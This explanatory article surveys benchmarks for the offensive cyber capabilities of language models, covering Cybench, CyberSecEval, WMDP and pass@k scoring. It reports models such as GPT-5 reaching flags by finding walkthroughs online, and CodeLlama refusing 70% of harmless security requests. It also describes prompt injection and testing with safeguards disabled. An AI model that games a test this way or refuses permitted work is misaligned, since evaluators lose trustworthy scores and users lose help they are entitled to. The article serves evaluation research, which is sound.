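# Benchmarks for measuring the offensive cyber capabilities of language models

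## What the tests ask a model to do and how an attempt becomes a score

Offensive cyber benchmarks are standardised tests of how well a language model can do the work of a computer attacker. A language model reads and writes text, so it needs other software to run its commands on a computer and return the results. Testers can then have it try to break into machines they have prepared. AI developers and governments use the scores to estimate how much a model could help someone break into systems, and how far it could get on its own.

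The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' offensive cyber skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, AISI wrote that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

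### The phases of an attack

An attacker usually starts by finding out which machines the target runs, what software is on them and who works there. The attacker then gets in through a flaw in exposed software, a stolen password or a deceptive email. The first account the attacker controls rarely has the rights to do much, so the attacker looks for a way to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. From that machine the attacker moves to others on the same network, often using credentials found along the way, until one provides the access needed for the goal, such as stealing data, spying or shutting something down.

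Security specialists have several standard lists of the stages of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) uses the seven-stage chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It combines this chain with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts observed attacker behaviour into tactics (goals) and techniques (methods for reaching them). Real attackers also return to earlier stages. The testing firm Irregular points out in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* that reconnaissance before an attack is an entirely different job from reconnaissance from a foothold inside the network.

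Benchmarks cover the phases of an attack unevenly. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that most attention went to exploitation and little to avoiding detection or maintaining access. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of command and control and of chaining several exploits were still lacking. Part of the gap has since closed, as Irregular now scores evasion as a separate domain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model averaged 56% on evasion and 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation.

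### Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the main reasons: the flawed code may not run in the way people deploy the software, the attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into anything useful. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides an attack into four levels. The model finds the vulnerability, reproduces it with an input that triggers it, runs unauthorised code on the target, and achieves something an attacker would want, such as stealing data.

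Test designers choose where on this path a task begins and ends, which determines what the score measures. *BountyBench* (2025), a Stanford benchmark built on 25 real systems, has separate Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a vulnerable version of the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser and the patch that fixes the flaw, so a good result is evidence about exploitation but almost no evidence about discovery. For most of its targets, Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model current products and no hint of where a flaw might be. Success there generally requires a zero-day (a vulnerability with no fix yet available) rather than an N-day (one with a published fix).

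### From exam questions to whole networks

The earliest tests consisted of questions. *CyberCertBench* (2026) says multiple-choice questions are appealing because they are easy to mark and to produce in bulk. A high score shows that the model has learned facts about security, but not whether it can apply them to a live machine.

In code-writing tests, the model writes all or part of a program. The best-known general example is HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It contains 164 hand-written Python problems, and they judged each answer by running it against small automatic tests, because two correct programs can look completely different. In security versions, the model must find or exploit a flaw in a short piece of code. A high score shows that the model can write working code to a clear specification,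 but not that it can work out what code an unfamiliar target requires.

In agentic tasks, the model repeatedly issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. A model run this way is called an agent. Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. Others use real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws on 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 projects. A high score shows that the model can find or use weaknesses in a self-contained target by trial and error, but not that it can combine such successes across a network.

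To test whole operations, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 hosts, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A high score on such a range shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access, but not that it would get past defenders who are watching and responding.

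Each kind of test came into use as models outgrew the one before. The older kinds are mostly still in use, but they lose their ability to distinguish between strong models, which is called saturation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), already lists the 2024 CTF benchmark Cybench among its "historical benchmarks".

### One attempt, step by step

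*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) is still the clearest example of how an agentic test works because it specifies every part of the test. A task starts with a description, which can consist of only an address on the test network, an instruction to capture the flag there, and a list of the files supplied.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The container runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. If there is a target, it runs in another container that the agent can reach only over the network. In one task, the agent also gets a copy of the target's source code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag is only on the live server, so the agent can't get it just by reading the files.

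Around the model sits the scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Zhang and colleagues write the loop as three operations at each time step t:

- Act: from its memory mₜ the agent produces a response rₜ that contains an action aₜ, in this case a command.
- Execute: the framework runs aₜ in the environment, whose state changes from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, and returns an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a file.
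- Update: the response and the observation go into the memory mₜ₊₁ for the next step.

The paper's own agent kept only the opening prompt and the last three rounds in memory, so it lost anything older that it had not carried forward in its notes.

The loop runs until the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Cybench limits the number of rounds. Most recent tests limit the number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per CTF task, counting output in full, new input at 23%, and total input, including text the model rereads, at 2%. For ExploitBench, it set a limit of 300 messages instead. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens on its narrower tasks and 100 million on its ranges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that attempts costing more than $3 counted as failures. Models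 often get further with more tokens, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

Finally, a program called the checker compares the submitted string with the real flag and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. Irregular uses the same method on real products by planting a secret value that becomes visible only if the model meets the security objective.

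Scoring hard tasks only 1 or 0 discards a lot of information, so designers give partial credit in various ways. Zhang and colleagues split each task into subtasks with their own questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered four of five correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. That run scores 0.8 on subtasks and 1 for the flag with guidance. The unguided score comes from a separate run without the questions. ExploitBench awards up to 16 markers for increasing degrees of control over the target, and CAISI reports the percentage of markers captured. AISI counts steps. In ten attempts at "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole range three times.

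### What pass@1 and pass@k measure

Models do not behave identically each time, so testers repeat the attempt. The plain success rate, averaged over tasks, is pass@1: the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The other common figure, pass@k, is the estimated probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues gave the estimator that most people now use. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then for any k up to n

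pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could draw from the record. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. A benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over its tasks.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no success, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, because errors in the estimated success rate do not cancel when the failure rate is raised to the fifth power.

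Pass@k scores with different values of k cannot be compared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 60%, and its pass@5 is 100% because only four attempts failed, so any five include a success. Comparing the new version's pass@1 of 60% with the old version's pass@5 of 92% would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

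A model's pass@5 can't be calculated from its overall pass@1 score alone. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 50%. A model with an even chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once, while its average success rate across attempts was 28%.

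Whether pass@1 or pass@k matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Zhuo and colleagues argue that criminals can tolerate repeated failures when each attempt is cheap, and for them pass@k is the natural measure. An intruder in a monitored network may get only one try before an alarm goes off. Pass@1 is closer to that case, but it probably overstates the intruder's chances when measured on a range without alarms. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, it is C(3, 2)/C(10, 2), or about 7%.

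All of these numbers come from small samples. With ten attempts and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. More attempts reduce that error on the task being tested, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks. When an average score over M tasks is used as an estimate for the wider population of such tasks, Milletarì and Kundu give its variance as (τ² + E[σ²])/M, where τ² is the spread in true success rates between tasks and σ² is the noise from a limited number of attempts at each. More attempts per task shrink only σ², so reducing the contribution of τ² requires more tasks. Adding tasks takes a lot of resources when each one is a whole network.

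### Who builds the tests, and under what conditions they run

University groups publish many of the open benchmarks, among them Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench. AI developers also write their own; DeepMind made 50 new challenges for its 2025 framework. Besides its ranges, AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI, which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, runs public benchmarks and some of its own. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irregular's suite, according to the firm's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking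 process.

The main reason to keep a suite private is to avoid contamination, the presence of its tasks or solutions in a model's training data. An agent with internet access can also look up solutions it has not memorised. When CAISI read transcripts of Cybench runs, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. DeepMind's team wrote unpublished challenges to avoid the problem. The drawback, which Zhang and colleagues noted when they released Cybench openly, is that nobody else can readily run a private test. Outsiders therefore have to take its scores on trust.

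Many published results come from models with some of their safeguards turned off. These safeguards are the refusals, filters and account controls that limit harmful use. CAISI turns some off because refusals would otherwise hide what a model can do. Testers seldom remove every safeguard. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had the outer safeguards disabled on the American models, but the refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed active. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Testing such a model without outer filters is close to the conditions an attacker would have, since people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards. For a closed model, the same kind of test measures capability, and Irregular warns against reading its GPT-5.6 Sol results as a direct assessment of how people could misuse the protected public version.

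## Multiple-choice questions and code-writing tests

The first security tests for language models gave the model a prompt and scored its reply. The model had no tools and no chance to check or correct its answer. Some tests measured what the model knew about attacks, some measured the code it wrote, and others measured whether it would help with an attack when asked.

### Questions about attack knowledge

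The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and computer attacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, of which 2,225 make up the cyber part, WMDP-Cyber. The public release of WMDP has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the full set cost more than $200,000 to develop. They started from a threat model, an account of how an attacker might use a language model at each of four stages: reconnaissance, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, exploitation, and post-exploitation (keeping control of a machine without anyone noticing). They then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these stages. Weaponization and vulnerability discovery account for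 1,455 of the cyber questions, or 65%, because Li and colleagues think this stage is often the hardest and that language models could help a lot with it. Many of these questions ask the model to interpret source code, low-level machine instructions or captured network traffic. Only 21 questions are about reconnaissance. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

Because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, the questions test knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as something an attacker would have to learn first, or one component of a weapon. The team removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. The cyber questions did not get this check because most of the concerns were about the other two fields. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the whole set against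 US export controls.

To score a model, the tester shows it a question with its four options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the answer, so random guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

When WMDP-Cyber launched, the open-weight models Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored 42.9% and 45.8% on it. If they guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 24% and 28% of the answers. Both models date from 2023, so their scores can't be used to judge what current models know.

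Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to test unlearning, which means training specific knowledge out of a model. Their method cut the two cyber scores to 24.9% and 29.2%, at or near the level of guessing. The scoring always picks one of the four letters, so a model can't openly refuse, but it might still contain knowledge that its answers don't show. To check this, the team trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the method had removed the knowledge rather than just hidden it. The method also removed a good deal of introductory computer-security knowledge, which defenders need.

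CyberMetric (2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test general security knowledge. GPT-3.5 generated up to 10,000 questions from standards, books and research papers, and human experts checked them. CTIBench, also from 2024, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of threat intelligence, the study of who carries out attacks and how. It also includes tasks closer to an analyst's work, such as matching the description of a vulnerability to a standard category of weakness.

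### Whether knowledge predicts attacking ability

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working attack.

There is good evidence that it is not enough. When Meta let its Llama 3 models attack a test machine in 2024, the models found the services running on it and sometimes identified vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit the machine failed.

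The claim that knowledge is necessary is weaker. It holds for a chatbot that has to answer from memory, but an agent can look up what it doesn't know. Zhuo and colleagues also point out that many attacks depend on reasoning about a system to find its weaknesses, which a model can do without having memorised an exploit. A low score on a closed-book exam is therefore fairly reassuring about a model without tools, but much less so about an agent with internet access.

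It is also uncertain how well WMDP-Cyber tracks more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this for biology, using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the biology questions as a proxy, but the check only compared two sets of questions and covered no cyber material.

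### CyberSecEval 1: insecure code and help with attacks

Meta's CyberSecEval series tests what models write. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, December 2023) introduced the first version, which has one test for insecure code and one for compliance with requests for help with attacks.

The insecure-code test measures how often a coding assistant accidentally suggests code that would leave its user's program open to attack. The Insecure Code Detector uses 189 rules to search open-source software for 50 risky practices in eight programming languages. Each match becomes a test case. In the autocomplete form, the model gets the ten lines before the risky code and has to continue them. In the instruction form, it has to fulfil a written request that a language model generated from the surrounding code. The detector then checks the outputs, and the score is the share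 in which it finds no insecure practice.

On average, 30% of the code suggestions from seven models in the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families were insecure. Models that were better at coding tended to make a higher share of insecure suggestions. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure ones. Because a model can also pass by writing code too poor to contain the risky practice, they measured how closely each output resembled the original code, as a rough check on quality.

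For the second test, offensive security engineers wrote sentence fragments of three types: an opening such as "As a researcher", a context for the request, and a technique from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They combined the fragments into full requests and had a language model rewrite them for variety. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten attack categories.

The model under test replies to each prompt three times. A pattern-matching program first looks for refusals. If it finds none, one language model describes what the reply would mean for an attack, and another judges whether the reply would help an attacker. The models gave helpful replies to 52% of requests on average, though the paper also reports 53%. They helped most often with ambiguous requests, such as those to find machines on a network, and least often with requests to evade detection or run an attacker's code.

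Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 of these judgements by hand. Of the replies the automatic judge labelled helpful, 94% were helpful (its precision), and it caught 84% of all helpful replies (its recall). If those rates hold for the whole test, the true share of helpful replies is 52% × 0.94/0.84, or about 58%. The reliability of the hand labels is unclear, since *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that the release gives no statistic for agreement between human raters. The judge only read the replies, so code that looked useful but didn't work could count as helpful.

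The larger problem is that this score mixes willingness with ability. The chance of a helpful reply is

P(helpful) = P(complies) × P(useful, given that it complies).

A model that answers every request but gives useful answers only 28% of the time gets the same score, 28%, as a model that refuses 65% of requests and gives useful answers to 80% of the rest. The second model would be much more dangerous if its refusals failed. Bhatt and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they found that the Code Llama models helped attackers more often than the Llama 2 models. They suggested that this might be because Code Llama was better at programming and because it may have had less safety training.

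### CyberSecEval 2: false refusals and exploitation puzzles

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack-help test on newer models in March and April 2024 and found that the average compliance rate had fallen to 28%. The two groups of models were different, so this does not show how any single model changed. The lower rate was probably due to less willingness to help rather than less skill. Direct refusals had become more common, and the team reasoned that models are unlikely to refuse technical requests without specific safety training.

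The second version introduced the false-refusal rate to show what those refusals cost legitimate users:

FRR = harmless requests the model refuses as unsafe / all harmless requests in the test.

The harmless requests are deliberately borderline. They concern security, including defence, and may look malicious to a model although they show no bad intent. Testers compare the false refusal rate (FRR) with the refusal rate for attack requests, because a model that refuses most attack requests and few harmless ones can distinguish between them. Several models had an FRR below 15%. CodeLlama-70B refused attack requests about as often as other leading models, but it also refused 70% of the harmless ones. Many of its refusals were probably triggered by the subject of security in general.

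The FRR solves only part of the problem, because it measures refusals but not the quality of the answers. A model that answers every harmless question badly has an FRR of zero. The FRR also doesn't show how useful a model's help would be if someone got past its refusals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, measured compliance and accuracy separately on realistic requests for cyber assistance. The leading models complied at high rates but were only moderately accurate, so on those tasks skill limited them more than refusals did. Safeguards also affect agentic tests, but in those tests a tester can at least check whether an attack worked.

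CyberSecEval 2 also added puzzles with a result that a program can check. Bhatt and colleagues contrasted their approach with CyberMetric and WMDP-Cyber, which they saw mainly as tests of how well a model retrieves information. In a puzzle, the model sees a program, typically about 100 lines long, and has to supply an input that makes it do something it should not. The puzzles cover four types of problem:

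- In string puzzles, the input must satisfy a list of conditions hidden in the code. The score is the share of conditions met.
- In database puzzles, the input must change a stored value through a flaw in how the program builds its database commands. The score is 0 or 1.
- In buffer-overflow puzzles, the input must be too long for the memory reserved for it and so overwrite a neighbouring value. Changing the value earns 0.5, and setting it correctly earns 1.
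- In advanced memory puzzles, the program contains one of a wider range of memory errors, which the model must trigger. The score is 0 or 1.

A generator writes most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised them. It also produces a working solution for each, which guarantees that the puzzle can be solved. The models did badly in 2024. Most scored zero on the database puzzles, though GPT-4 scored 20%, and most scored zero on buffer overflows. Models with better general programming skills did better overall, and Bhatt and colleagues expected scores to rise as those skills improved.

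Two other additions test whether the model is a weak point in a product. The first uses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads so that it follows them instead of the developer's. According to the paper's abstract, 26% to 41% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, but its conclusion gives a range of 13% to 47%. The second measures how often models comply with requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets them run programs. They complied with 35% of those requests on average. Neither test measures how well a model could attack someone else's system.

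### CyberSecEval 3: phishing and autonomous attacks

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) added three tests of offensive ability and applied the suite to Meta's Llama 3 models. One was a trial with people, which a later section covers. The other two tested deception by email or chat and autonomous attacks on a computer.

In the deception test, the model gets a goal, such as persuading someone to install malicious software, and converses with a second language model that plays the victim. Each victim has an invented job, interests and background. A language model also grades the attempt. Four people each rated ten conversations per model on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Their ratings correlated strongly with the automatic grades (r = 0.89), but the sample was small. A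 simulated victim may also be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

For this test, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lack the usual safety training. This addresses the confound more directly than the FRR does, because a model with no trained refusals can fail only through lack of skill. Meta had these versions because it trained Llama 3, but it had no helpful-only version of GPT-4 Turbo. Any refusals by GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have lowered its score and made Llama 3 look relatively better.

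In the autonomous test, Llama 3 issued commands from one virtual machine against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, choosing each command based on earlier results. The test was therefore agentic, though it used very little scaffolding. In 85 runs, the model found open services efficiently but never exploited a vulnerability or kept access to the machine. Three language models also judged how many smaller challenges each model had completed, and on the easiest level Llama 3 70B completed more than half. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

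The older tests showed only small differences between models. When completing code, Llama 3 405B made insecure suggestions 31% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 30%. On the exploitation puzzles, Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by just over 20%, which the team called incremental progress. The team also tested the Llama Guard 3 safety filter. Applying it to both requests and replies cut Llama 3 405B's harmful compliance by about half but raised the false refusal rate from almost nothing to 10%. Applying it only to replies resulted in a false refusal rate of 2%.

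In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 49% as the best result for attack generation on CyberSecEval 3. A single percentage is hard to interpret because the suite scores persuasion, compliance and exploitation by different rules. It is also a poor guide to current exploitation skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on Irregular's agentic exploitation tests.

### CyberSecEval 4: the turn to defence

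The fourth version, from 2025, keeps the earlier tests but aims to encourage tools for defenders. Its main addition is AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) introduced that April. It contains 136 real vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it crash. The model receives the crash report and the relevant source code and has to write a patch. If the patched program fails to build or still crashes, the model receives the error and can try again.

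A patch can stop a crash by breaking the feature that caused it, so AutoPatchBench also fuzzes the patched program and then compares its internal state with that of a version fixed by human developers. Meta tested several models on an easier subset of 113 vulnerabilities. The models stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but their patches passed every check in only 5% to 11% of cases.

Some incorrect patches passed even the full set of checks. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that stopped the crash. Of these, 44 survived ten minutes of renewed fuzzing, and 12 also passed the comparison with the human fix. Security experts accepted only 5 as correct. The models in this trial are now several generations old, but strict checks are still needed. Tests of attacks have the same problem when they count a crash as success.

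CyberSecEval 4 also returned to multiple-choice questions with *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which tests models on the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. In some questions the model must interpret logs of what a suspicious program did when run in isolation, and in others it must draw conclusions from reports about attackers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that an answer counts as correct only if the model selects all the right options and no others. A second measure gives partial credit by dividing the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number in either. If the correct answer is A and C and the model chooses A, B and C, it gets 0 on the strict measure and 2/3 on the other.

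Strict scoring makes guessing much less effective than on WMDP. With five options, for example, a random choice among the 31 possible non-empty answers succeeds about 3% of the time. Cyber Security News reported that models scored roughly 15% to 28% on malware analysis and 43% to 53% on threat intelligence at launch. Multiple-choice tests that require careful reading of long technical documents can therefore still be hard for models. However, they only test interpretation, and a model can do well without being able to act on what it has understood.

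### What a single answer leaves out

A second look at the CyberSecEval 2 puzzles gave the clearest evidence of what one-reply tests miss. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, noted that the original test required the model to reply with only its final answer, so the model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or find out that its input had failed. Human researchers, by contrast, form a guess, test it and revise it many times.

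Glazunov and Brand put the same puzzles into Naptime, a scaffold that let the model browse the code, run calculations in Python and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the software checked each proposed solution automatically. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo were as follows:

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original test, one answer | 0.05 | 0.16 |
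| One answer, with better crash detection | not tested | 0.32 |
| Best of 20 answers without tools | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Repetition alone helped only a little on buffer overflows. Twenty answers without tools scored 0.20, all from partial solutions, while a single attempt with tools scored 0.71. The model evidently already had much of the necessary ability but could not use it in the original test.

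The results for the advanced memory puzzles are less clear. Better crash detection alone doubled the original score, and giving the model tools added only a few more points on a single attempt. Glazunov and Brand also found that many of these puzzles had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, the best-of-20 score with tools fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Tools still helped, but part of the apparent improvement came from flaws in the test.

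The wording of the task also affected results. The original buffer-overflow prompt did not say that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. This may have made refusals less likely, but it also left the goal unclear for weaker models. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining the goal, the best-of-20 score for Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Giving the model tools did not make the puzzles realistic, because every program contained a flaw that the model could always reach by typing an input. Glazunov and Brand stressed that much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control there. They called for harder and more realistic benchmarks that let models form a hypothesis, test it and try again. Many such tasks already existed as capture-the-flag challenges, which people had used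 for years to train and compare human hackers.

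## Capture-the-flag challenges

Hackers have competed in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests since 1993, when the DEF CON conference held the first. Benchmarks mostly draw on "Jeopardy-style" contests, in which teams earn points for solving separate puzzles, rather than attack-defence contests, in which teams protect their own machines while attacking everyone else's.

### Flags and puzzle categories

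A flag makes a good automatic check because the string is long and arbitrary, so a model is very unlikely to guess it. The model can take any route to the flag because only the result counts. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers could use the same check as a reward signal in training.

A model can obtain the correct flag without exploiting the intended vulnerability, so *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined the full records of attempts at 240 challenges.

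Most suites use six categories of puzzle:

- Cryptography: recover a message from encryption that someone designed or used badly.
- Web: exploit a flaw in a website to reach protected data.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without its source code.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": exploit a flaw in a compiled program, often in how it handles memory. The difficulty depends partly on which mitigations (built-in defences) the puzzle's author has left on.
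- Forensics: recover hidden or damaged data from files, memory or recorded network traffic.
- Miscellaneous: anything else, such as mobile apps.

A model's overall score on a suite depends on the suite's mix of categories. In NYU CTF Bench, cryptography and reverse engineering make up 103 of the 200 challenges, while web has 19 and forensics 15.

### InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench

InterCode-CTF (2023) contains 100 puzzles from PicoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. The puzzles took the benchmark's creators an average of 3.5 minutes each. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that better prompting has raised scores from 40% to 95%. The early scores therefore understated what models could do, and the benchmark can now barely distinguish between strong models.

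NYU CTF Bench moved up to university-level puzzles from CSAW, a contest organised by students at New York University. The puzzles date from 2017 to 2023. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and checked by hand which ones still worked, since old puzzles often depend on outdated software. They had validated 200 by the time of publication. *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight of these because they did not start reliably, so an agent that solved all the others would score 96% on the full set.

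Shao and colleagues gave each model five attempts per challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4 did best, solving 10 of the 200 challenges (5%), a figure *CyberEvolver* calculates from the results by category. Mixtral and Llama 3 solved none. The agent software included a command for giving up, and Claude 3 used it in 53% of its failures, so its low score may partly reflect its tendency to give up.

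The comparison with human teams was less clear. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median of 1,321 among 53 teams, but zero in the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after Claude 3's training data ended, which suggests that the model may have seen solutions to the 2022 puzzles. But a single puzzle can be worth 500 points, so a few lucky solves could also explain the difference. GPT-4, by contrast, scored nothing in the 2022 events but earned 300 points in the 2023 qualifying round, where the median was 225.

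Researchers then raised scores by building better agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists 13.5% for EnIGMA, which gave models interactive tools such as debuggers, and 19.0% for D-CIPHER, which divided the work among three agents. A later system, STRIATUM-CTF, came first among 22 teams in a live competition. The survey warns against comparing results from different platforms, but live contests have the advantage of usually using new puzzles.

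Specialised agents may now matter less. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with several agents of increasing complexity built for the study, using 30 web challenges that cover 14 types of vulnerability. Claude Code solved 19 and did about as well as the purpose-built agents. Both approaches struggled with the same kinds of challenge.

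### Cybench

Cybench (2024) was the first open suite with professional-level CTF puzzles. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. They wrote a solution script for each task and run these scripts automatically to confirm that every task still works.

Earlier suites measured difficulty by points, which contest organisers set before anyone has tried the puzzles. Cybench instead uses first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve the puzzle during the contest. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The puzzles are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a model that improves steadily should keep solving new ones.

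First solve time comes from the fastest team, so a typical professional might need much longer. It also depends on how many strong teams entered and when they started on the puzzle, which makes times from different contests hard to compare.

At launch, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with a single attempt per task. The agent had up to 15 rounds of commands in the unguided runs and up to five for each subtask question in the guided ones. These were the results for the five best models:

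| Model | Flags captured, unguided | Flags captured, guided | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The benchmark has 40 tasks, so each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent decline with guidance is a difference of one task, which could easily be chance. The subtask scores show larger differences. The model o1-preview solved the highest share of subtasks but captured only four flags, so it often worked out parts of an attack that it could not finish.

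First solve time predicted the unguided results well. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken humans up to 11 minutes, and none solved a task that had taken longer. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. On the hardest task, Robust CBC, models failed even when a subtask pointed them to the right kind of attack.

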